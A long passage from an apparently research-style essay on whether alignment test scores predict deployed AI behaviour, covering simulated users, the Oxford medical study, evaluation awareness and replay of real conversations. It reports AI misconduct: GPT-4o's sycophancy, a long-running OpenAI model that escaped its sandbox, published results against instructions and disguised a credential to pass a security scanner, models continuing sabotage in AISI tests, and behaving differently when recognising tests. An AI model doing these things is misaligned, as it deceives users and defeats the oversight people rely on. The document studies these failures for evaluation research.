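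An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. With the same agent and all 115 retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues measured a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This difference is larger than many gaps between alignment methods in earlier sections, so a comparison has to use the same simulated user for every method.

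### The Oxford medical study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues; preprint 2025, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how far simulation can mislead. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

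The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to four groups. Three groups could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. The researchers also tested the three models alone with the full scenario, and then replaced the participants with simulated patients in 300 conversations.

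| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who had a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

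The transcripts show two points at which the models' knowledge was lost. In a sample of 30 conversations, users gave incomplete information at the start of 16, and they added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Across all conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, well below their score when given the full scenario. Only about half of these correct suggestions reached the participants' final answers. The models named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were not very good at picking the right ones. A judge that read only the models' replies would have missed that participants left correct suggestions out of their answers.

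The models' scores on exam questions did not predict how well people did when using them. On 236 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, about the same conditions, the models in some cases scored above 80% while people using them scored below 20%.

Simulated patients predicted people's scores little better. If they matched people perfectly, a scenario on which they scored 10 points higher would also be one on which people scored 10 points higher, a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the right action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. With ten scenarios for each model, these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a weak relationship, but they do rule out a slope of 1. Simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten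 chose a wrong one.

One likely reason is that the simulated patient was a language model with a lot of medical knowledge. It had the whole scenario and could probably identify which symptoms mattered, or work out the answer without help. Google Research's *ConvApparel* describes the same weakness in simulated shoppers, which can show unusual patience and sometimes encyclopaedic knowledge.

In the same study, when the models were tested without people, GPT-4o chose the right action in 64.7% of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%. People who used either model did not differ significantly from the control group, and GPT-4o's 16-point lead shrank to a few points at most. This is a warning for alignment researchers, though the study compared different companies' models and measured medical skill.

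The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting, and a person with a real headache might describe it more fully or panic. Bean and colleagues tried only one way of simulating patients, so a better simulation might have matched the participants more closely.

### Changes in the user over weeks

Even a perfectly realistic conversation with a simulated user ends after a few minutes. It can show that a model wrote a student's essay, but not whether the student wrote worse essays a month later. MIT Media Lab similarly says of ImpactBench that passing a metric for supporting users' independence does not show that a model makes anyone more independent.

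Evidence about such effects must come from people who use a model for longer. In 2025, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. They assigned each participant to a text chatbot, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less contact with other people.

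Fang and colleagues assigned the kind of chatbot but not the amount of use, so their study does not show that heavy use made people lonely. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The study also assigned conversation topics, which provide better evidence of cause and effect. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence. A judge reading one transcript could not have detected either effect.

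The trial compared ways of using a chatbot, not alignment methods. Researchers could use the same design to compare two copies of one model trained with different alignment methods. A simulated user could play out four weeks of conversations, but any increase in its loneliness would be the simulating model's prediction of how people change. Researchers would need trials like this one to check that prediction.

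### The defence of simulation

Some tests are impossible or unethical to run with people. It would be wrong to recruit teenagers in a mental health crisis to find out whether a chatbot makes the crisis worse. Researchers can also use simulated users to create rare situations on demand. If something happens in one conversation out of 10,000, a researcher would need about 300,000 ordinary conversations to see it 30 times.

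Realism matters less in adversarial tests, because giving dangerous advice to a simulated user is still a failure. Such a test can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. Simulated users can also err in the opposite direction from those in customer service tests. SPINE's simulated user, for example, is probably more stubborn than most people.

Google Research calls live testing with people prohibitively expensive. That is true for a team that wants to check every training run, but a large AI company could afford it for an important release. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each for up to two conversations. At that rate, ImpactBench's 48,540 conversations would cost about £55,000 in fees, plus the cost of recruitment, supervision and ethical review.

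*SimulatorArena* (2025) also provides some direct evidence for simulation, based on 909 annotated conversations between people and models about maths tutoring and writing documents. When simulated users had a profile of a person's background and writing style, their ratings of assistants agreed closely with people's. Both tasks are cooperative, and the user's own knowledge probably matters less in them than in a medical emergency.

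### What would settle the matter

Simulated users can rank alignment methods correctly without behaving exactly like people. As with scaffolds, an error that shifts every method's score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

None of the studies above tested whether the error from simulating users is the same for every alignment method. Seshadri and colleagues used a single agent, and so did Zhou and colleagues in their study with people. Bean and colleagues used three models, but these came from different companies.

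To test this directly, researchers would train four copies of one model, each with a different method, and randomly assign people to the copies. Several simulated users would then attempt the same tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%, the researchers would need about 385 conversations with people per method, or about 1,540 in total. At the Oxford rate, the fees would total less than £2,000. Checking that simulated users reproduce the size of a gap, and not just its direction, would require more conversations.

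If simulated users and people ranked the methods in the same order across several kinds of task, researchers could use simulated users for most comparisons and repeat a small part of each one with people, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. They also advise testing a simulated user against a different group of people from the one used to improve it, since it could otherwise match only the people it was improved with. If the rankings differed, doing well with simulated users would not show that a method does well with people.

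## Do test results hold once a model is in use?

Tests with volunteers can still miss what happens when millions of people use a model for their own purposes. OpenAI has described three problems that became clear only once customers or its own staff used its models. Outsiders can't check the details, but a company has little reason to exaggerate the failures of its own tests.

### Three cases from OpenAI

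In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the old version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed testing. Offline tests, which use stored prompts rather than live users, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone than sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision.

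None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, so the case doesn't show that a single-turn test for it would have missed the problem. The case is also a warning about tests with real users. The A/B test had real people using the real product, but it measured their approval through the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the training signal. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test that counts approval. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

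OpenAI believes the sycophancy came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Comparisons of alignment methods usually change one thing at a time, so they would not reveal such a combined effect.

In August 2025, after several people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) stated that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. Researchers had already seen this pattern in simulated conversations, and OpenAI, which has access to real ones, confirmed it. OpenAI gave no failure rates, so it is unclear how common the problem was.

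In a 2026 follow-up, OpenAI reported that giving GPT-5.5 Instant short summaries of safety-relevant context improved its safe responses by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations, so they don't show how much failures fell once the model was in use.

The most recent case is a model built to work alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, while this one often kept looking for a way around it. The model once spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran code. It then published its results on a public website, although OpenAI had told it to post them only on an internal channel. In another incident, it disguised a login credential to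 get past a security scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so approving actions one at a time was not enough.

The sandbox escape happened while OpenAI was running a benchmark whose instructions asked for public submission. A test could therefore have revealed this behaviour before staff began using the model, if it had run long enough and checked for unauthorised actions.

These cases prove that a model can pass its tests and still fail in use, but they can't show how often this happens, because companies rarely publish accounts of releases that went as expected.

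### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

A test can also mislead when the model recognises it as a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. They measure it by searching a model's reasoning and replies for remarks about being tested, or by showing the model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test.

Souly and colleagues used both methods at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In scenarios that gave a model a chance to sabotage safety research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively. These figures include passing remarks, after which the model often continued as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not see its reasoning.

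Counting remarks about being tested therefore measures what a model writes, which may differ from what it has recognised. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more of these remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent and differently worded refusals, not to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. Anthropic also warns that choosing transcripts without such remarks is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

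Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared tests with real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 produced all the replies, and separate copies of it read the transcripts. The last column counts reasoning about oversight in general, which the researchers call metagaming. All figures are percentages:

| Source of the transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoned about being in an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
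|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Tests of scheming against developers | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests of cheating on a task's scoring | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 100.00 | 0 | 29.06 |
| MonorepoBench (long coding tasks) | 99.51 | 0 | 16.91 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93 | 0 | 1.46 |

When asked, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every test transcript as a test, but it rarely reasoned about oversight while solving AIME problems. So a model that can identify a test doesn't necessarily think about it during the task.

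Fixed and artificial prompts are easy to recognize as tests because they tend to share a format. The cues in the model's reasoning were obvious ones, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer under a particular file name. Some real conversations look the same, and the 5.38% came largely from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Making a test longer doesn't remove these cues, as the coding results show. Each extra turn also gives the tester another chance to write something implausible. Souly and colleagues' more realistic version of Petri reduces this problem. They ran ordinary coding tasks through it and asked models to distinguish the results from real use. The best model chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

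Models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work because the task was unusual. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable. The ability to tell them apart matters less if a model would be just as likely to take the same task for a test in real use.

AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, extended the work to 297 scenarios and four newer Claude models. AISI found no case in which a model started to sabotage research unprompted. When asked, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use, so AISI could not rule out that they were behaving better because they recognised the test.

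AISI also gave each model a transcript in which the sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Models that had tied at zero when they started from scratch differed on this test. Few real conversations begin this way, though one model might take over work from another. Nobody knows how well the test predicts sabotage that a model starts itself.

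### When recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test distorts a score only if the model then behaves differently. Let $w$ be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, $f_R$ its failure rate in those runs and $f_U$ its failure rate in the others. The tester measures

$$f_{\text{test}}=w f_R+(1-w)f_U$$

If the tasks are similar and the model almost never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in use will be close to $f_U$. The test then understates that rate by $w(f_U-f_R)$. This error is zero when $f_R$ and $f_U$ are equal, even if the model recognises every test.

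Evaluation awareness can also change which alignment method looks better. Suppose two methods each produce a model that fails 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 4% of the time otherwise. If method A's model recognises 20% of tests and method B's recognises 60%, their measured failure rates are 3.4% and 2.2%. B looks safer, although both models would fail 4% of the time in use.

Training can change how often a model recognises that it is being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, says that some alignment training on OpenAI's o3 model at least doubled its evaluation awareness. A researcher who compares methods without measuring awareness could mistake the increase for better behaviour.

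Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues used a model to judge whether thoughts about being tested affected GPT-5.2's decisions. According to that model, such thoughts affected decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed user conversations.

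The size of the effect is harder to measure. Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would be misleading, because models may mention a test mostly in extreme scenarios, where they would behave differently anyway. A better experiment would randomly include or omit cues that suggest a test in the same scenario, then compare the failure rates.

### Replaying real conversations

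Researchers can avoid many of these cues by building tests from real traffic. OpenAI researchers described this approach in December 2025 as "production evaluations" and now call it "deployment simulation". They choose user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model and delete everything after each chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply. A judge model checks every reply against a list of known failures, and an automated audit looks for new kinds of failure.

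The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers run the same judge on real conversations with that model and compare the two rates. They express the error as a factor:

$$E=\max\left(\frac{\hat r}{r},\frac{r}{\hat r}\right)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the forecast and $r$ is the rate in use. A forecast of double or half the rate in use has an error of 2.

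Replay tests a single reply, but one that continues a real conversation, which may be long. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Replay therefore seems to remove most of the signs that let models recognise other tests, at least in ordinary chat.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of failure. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies, ordered from the smallest error to the largest:

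| Failure | Rate in use, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate in use, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

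OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the GPT-5 forecasts. The forecast for violent wrongdoing matched the real rate to one decimal place, and the method correctly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later confirmed that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast was 21 times too low.

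### Are the forecasts better than a simple guess?

The simplest forecast is that a new model will fail as often as the one before it. Replay was closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 failures, little better than chance, and its average score across all 20 was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues note that replay won in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But choosing those cases puts the simple forecast at a disadvantage, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least that factor in those cases. Developers also can't know before release which rates will change.

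Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecasts and real rates on a logarithmic scale, over three releases. A high correlation is less impressive here because some failures are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecasts and real rates, but GPT-5.2's old rates correlate almost as strongly with those real rates, at about 0.87.

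OpenAI filed its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. These forecasts did not beat the simple guess or OpenAI's existing tests by a statistically significant margin. The researchers then improved the method and filed new forecasts in April, after the release but before they saw the results. The new forecasts clearly beat the existing tests, but corrections made after the researchers had seen the results weakened the advantage, and they no longer treat it as confirmed.

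The existing tests are a fixed set of difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had failed. Companies often use such sets to decide whether a model is safer than the last one. Across 27 cases, covering three releases and nine kinds of forbidden content, replay correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common 20 times, and the fixed set did so 16 times. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right 12 times and the fixed set 7 times.

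Three of the fixed set's six errors in that group concerned extremist content. None of the models failed on any of those prompts, so the set could not predict a change in either direction. Harder prompts might have fixed this, so the result is evidence against this set more than against fixed prompts in general. Still, predicting the right direction 16 times out of 27 is a weak basis for claiming that a new model will be safer in use.

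### What replay leaves out

The user's messages in a replayed conversation are recorded, so the user can't react to the new model. If the new model flatters someone who is angry, the test ends before the person can become angrier. The earlier replies also come from the old model, so the test can't show whether the new one would build on its own mistakes or habits.

Williams and colleagues measured part of this problem after the release by replaying GPT-5.4 on users' real conversations with it and comparing the results with those from GPT-5.2's conversations. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without the technical differences between the replay and the live product. In preliminary trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

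This is some of the best evidence that a test of one reply can be useful, provided the reply follows a realistic history. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 behave similarly in many respects, and a model with a strong new tendency, as GPT-4o had in April 2025, could change its users' conversations much more. The threefold underestimate for emotional reliance may be due to the lack of a live user, since reliance can build up over a conversation, but it could equally have a technical cause, because the forecasts for harassment and hateful content were also too low.

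The published rates also average over early and late replies. A failure that happens mostly after fifty messages could have a low overall rate and still be common among people who talk to a model for that long. OpenAI could check this by reporting rates separately for each stage of a conversation.

Replay can also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect replay at its current scale to measure failures that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In April 2025, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each had sent one message a week, a failure at that threshold would have happened 2,500 times a week. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million would have less than a 10% chance of including a case.

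Replay is also harder when a model can act. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model simulate the results of its actions. In a trial based on about 120,000 runs by coding agents inside OpenAI, a judge model tried to tell real endings from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had past tool results, a copy of the code and read-only access to some services, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. But a simulation that convinces a judge model may still fail to predict how often an agent will cause harm.

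### Who can run such a test

Only the developer has recent private conversations. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, so even its own sample doesn't represent all use.

Outsiders can replay WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 of them, the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. In 63.9% of comparisons, they correctly predicted from WildChat which of two GPT-5 models would fail less often.

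Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat conversations to predict how often models fail in use. They call the predictions surprisingly accurate, but the range is wide, with 95% of them within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They also ranked five OpenAI models on each failure, and the rankings on WildChat had an average correlation of 0.57 with the rankings in use. Predictions were much worse for failures connected with tools and long tasks, which are largely absent from WildChat.

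Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found any problem in their replies to WildChat conversations. About two-thirds of these conversations had no more than two user messages. For 11 models, the ranking had a correlation of 0.973 with results from Petri, whose multi-turn conversations are designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. This agreement supports the view that short tests can rank different companies' models, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mainly reflect ordinary quality, such as making fewer things up. If newer models do better on both tests, release date alone could explain much of the agreement.

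### Monitoring after release

Some failures will appear only in use, so a developer also needs to be able to notice and respond to them. Companies already measure their deployed products, and OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days. But that problem affected many users at once, and a rare or gradual one would be harder to spot.

After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run instead of single actions and can pause it until the user has checked what the model is doing. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases, but it gives no numbers. The model may not misbehave in the same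 way in a replay, so some of the improvement could be chance.

Researchers check a forecast against the failure rates found by monitoring, but those rates also depend on a judge. OpenAI used the same judge before and after release. If that judge misses subtle lies in both settings, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are too low.

The failure rate in use also changes over time. In OpenAI's data, the median failure rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, partly because the company changed the system prompt and other settings. A developer's overall judgement can change too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 downgraded the safety verdict the company had given itself in February.

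### How to find out whether scores predict failures

A company could settle much of the question by publishing forecasts of failure rates before each release. It would make one set from single-turn tests, one from long test conversations and one from replay. After release, people who don't know the forecasts would check a random sample of the judge's decisions. A type of test would be useful if it predicted failure rates better than the previous model's rates did, over several releases and for all the failures on the list, including those whose rates didn't change. A single release with 20 failures isn't enough, because one technical fault can distort many of the forecasts at once.

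To test whether scores predict which alignment method is safer in use, a company could train two copies of a model with different methods, make sure both were safe enough to release, and assign users to them at random. It would then check whether the copy with the better test scores also failed less often in use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 20 and 30 per 100,000 replies, it would need about 392,000 replies from each copy. The true number would be higher because replies in the same conversation are not independent. A university group could hardly collect that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could do so in an A/B test.

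## What a fairer comparison of methods would measure and report

Two groups have written practical instructions based on criticism of current tests. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for safety tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a form for reporting alignment results and a protocol for collecting them. Researchers could use most of both sets of instructions to compare training methods, although neither set is mainly about that.

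### Anthropic's recommendations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes safety tests as measuring how likely a model is to contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be, rather than what the model can do. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on safety tests, so the claim is only as sound as those tests.

A fairer comparison starts by defining what is being measured, before anyone writes a prompt. According to the newspaper Business Standard, developers should begin with a clearly defined question about the behaviour, and ask psychologists, biologists or other specialists what counts as harmful and what a good reply would be. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a $5 million grant programme, similarly asks researchers to state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail. Fixing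 the definition in advance also stops researchers from choosing the measure that favours their own method after they have seen the results.

Anthropic separates observational tests, which show how a model behaves, from causal tests, which show whether an intervention changed its behaviour. A comparison of DPO with PPO is a causal test, so the starting model, preference data and tuning effort should be the same for both. A company that finds its new model safer than its old one has only made an observation. If it changed the data, training method and system prompt together, it can't attribute the improvement to any one of them.

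For longer tests, Anthropic has one model play the user and react to the tested model's answers. In one example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. The intention is clear from the whole conversation, though each question may look harmless alone. A conversation fails if any reply is inappropriate. Ryan quotes the reason in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*: a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

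A model could pass such a test by refusing everything, so Anthropic also wants developers to measure needless refusals. Declining to engage with a user in a suicidal crisis, for example, is a failure. In cybersecurity, a model should withhold instructions for an attack but still explain how to defend against one. A comparison therefore needs the rates of both harmful responses and needless refusals, and a method is clearly better only if it lowers one without raising the other.

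Judge models need checking too. As Business Standard reports, Anthropic warns that they may overlook harmful information, favour long replies or prefer models from their own developer. A judge might pass a dangerous reply because it includes a warning. Anthropic recommends comparing judges with human experts, and researchers can use the result to correct their scores. If a judge catches a share $s$ of the conversations that really failed and wrongly fails a share $f$ of the good ones, the true failure rate is

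$$p=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-f}{s-f}$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the rate that the judge reports. Suppose a judge fails 30% of conversations for each of two methods and catches 90% of the real failures in both. If it wrongly fails 5% of the first method's good conversations and 12% of the second's, the true failure rates are about 29% and 23%. The experts therefore have to check enough conversations from each method separately, because a mixed sample would hide the difference.

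Anthropic also asks developers to report statistical uncertainty and document the test settings so that others can repeat the work. Ryan lists its three priorities as defining the measure before testing, checking judges against people and reporting uncertainty. Longer conversations are not among them, so a small research group could follow all three with single prompts and improve on much of current practice.

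### The alignment profile

Vishwarupe and colleagues want every paper that claims to improve alignment to fill in a form with six rows. The last column below applies it to Yang and colleagues' comparison of CPO with DPO:

| Row | What to report | CPO and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Level of the claim | Model, response, interaction or deployment | Response |
| 2. Model-level evidence | Training methods, tests and main scores | Both methods applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct; AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard |
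| 3. Interactional evidence | Scores on the eight dimensions of the benchmark audit, such as clarification and memory | Not measured |
| 4. Scaffold | System prompt, memory, retrieval, tools and interface, and whether they stayed fixed | One prompt and one reply throughout |
| 5. Context | Users, type of task, oversight and accountability | General instructions, no particular users |
| 6. Scope of the claim | The models, scaffolds and contexts that the evidence covers | First replies by these trained models to prompts of this kind |

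The form doesn't certify anything, and researchers may answer "not measured" in every interactional row. But if they also claim in the paper that their method makes deployed assistants safer, any reviewer can see that the claim goes beyond what they measured.

The form takes minutes to fill in, and many papers would especially benefit from the last row. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 72 (34%) state which risks they leave out. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading safety tests as scientists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the result supports. Researchers answer the second question in row 6.

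However, the form lacks some of the most important information for comparing methods. It has no row for the number of training runs, the effort spent tuning each method or the uncertainty of the difference between them. Without two more rows, a complete profile of Yang and colleagues' comparison could still present CPO's narrow lead on AlpacaEval 2 with no warning about sampling error.

### The fixed-scaffold protocol

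The protocol behind row 4 uses the four versions of a system described earlier: plain, ask first, plan first and help to verify. Vishwarupe and colleagues have tried these system prompts on 180 transcripts, but the full study they propose needs human participants. Each task in that study would omit some information, such as a traveller's dietary needs or a detail of what a program should do.

The researchers would measure four outcomes:

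- Success: whether the result respects the unstated needs, which the researchers list before the study.
- Repair: how many corrections the user starts for each one that the system starts.
- Reliance: whether users are more confident when the system is right than when it is wrong.
- Accountability: whether users can explain afterwards what the system did and why.

Each participant would use all four versions, in an order set by a Latin square so that each version comes first, second, third and last equally often. Before they begin, the researchers would register their hypotheses, their rule for stopping and their reasons for excluding data.

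Comparing two alignment methods would require running both trained models in all four versions, or eight combinations in all. The most useful result would be how much the gap between the methods changes between versions. If method A leads by 10 points in the plain version and by 9 to 11 in the others, the choice of scaffold hardly affects the ranking.

If the same people try all eight combinations, someone who has just used the version that asks questions may volunteer more details in the next one. Balancing the order spreads this effect evenly but doesn't remove it, and Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that practice sessions would only reduce it. Using separate groups would avoid the problem, but the study would need many more people.

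### A worked design for two methods

Suppose researchers train copies of one starting model with methods A and B. They write 200 scenarios in which a user seeks something harmful, and run each scenario five times with each method. Every conversation lasts 20 turns and uses the same simulated user. A judge reads each transcript once and marks the first reply that fails.

This gives 1,000 conversations per method but not 1,000 independent results. If a scenario is easy, a model will probably pass it all five times, so the fifth run adds little information. Let $N$ be the number of conversations, $m$ the number of runs per scenario and $r$ the correlation between the results of two runs of one scenario. The effective sample size, the number of independent conversations that would give the same precision, is

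$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)r}=\frac{1000}{1+4\times0.5}\approx333$$

The value of 0.5 for $r$ is an assumption, and a pilot would have to estimate the actual value. The near-identical outcomes of the simulated patients in the Oxford medical study suggest it could be much higher. With $r=0.9$, the effective sample size would be about 217, little more than the number of scenarios.

With an effective size of 333, a failure rate of 30% has a 95% interval of about 5 percentage points either way. A researcher who treated all 1,000 conversations as independent would report about 3. Running the same 200 scenarios more times would barely help, because the effective size can never exceed 200 divided by $r$, or 400. Running 1,000 different scenarios once each would take the same number of conversations and give 1,000 independent results, so repetition makes sense mainly when good scenarios are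 hard to write.

Repeated runs are more valuable if they also cover variation in training. The researchers could train five copies with each method and run every scenario once with each copy. The test would need no more conversations, but it could show whether one method still leads after retraining. Training would take more compute, and the analysis would have to treat variation among the copies as a further source of error.

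### Reading the failure curve

The main result is a curve that shows the share of conversations with at least one failure by each turn. The two invented methods from the case for longer conversations, A with a steady failure rate and B with a rising one, show how to read it. If the measured rates matched the true ones and the effective size were 333 at every turn, the researchers would report these percentages:

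| By turn | A | B | A minus B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 to 3.2 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 0.8 to 8.6 |
| 10 | 18.3 | 15.1 | −2.5 to 8.8 |
| 20 | 33.2 | 44.3 | −18.4 to −3.7 |

B is significantly safer by turn 5, but A is significantly safer by turn 20. A researcher who chose the turn after seeing the results could report either method as safer. The report should include the whole curve, and the researchers should name the turn for their main comparison before they start.

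This design would detect the difference at turn 20 about 84% of the time, but it is much less likely to detect small differences. Near a failure rate of 30%, the smallest gap it can reliably detect is about 10 points if researchers treat the two methods' results as independent. Both methods face the same scenarios, so pairing the results by scenario could lower this to about 6 points if the methods' failure rates on individual scenarios have a correlation of 0.8. By comparison, AlpacaEval 2 can detect a difference of about 4 points between first replies.

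A second set of scenarios, all harmless, would give a separate curve for needless refusals, and running it at the same size would double the amount of testing. Averaging the two curves would hide whether a method had merely become more cautious.

The curve also gives every scenario equal weight, although some requests are far more common than others. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku with request rates from WildChat, but two of their four results don't match their inputs. For the queries from 100,000 conversations, they report 1,150 unrefused requests for violence and extremism and 120 for sexual content. Their inputs give about 150 and 900, which reverses the order of the two categories.

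The idea is still useful if researchers also report the unweighted results, since a rare request can be the most dangerous. It also needs a better measure of failure than non-refusal, because a reply can be safe without being a refusal. Researchers could also weight results by severity, but the basis for this is currently weak. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify their levels with something like earlier research or an industry standard.

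### What the design costs

Each 20-turn conversation takes 20 calls to the model under test, 20 to the simulated user and one to the judge, so a thousand conversations take 41,000 calls per method. A test with 805 single prompts takes 1,610 calls, because each prompt needs one reply and one verdict. The 20-turn test therefore needs about 25 times as many calls.

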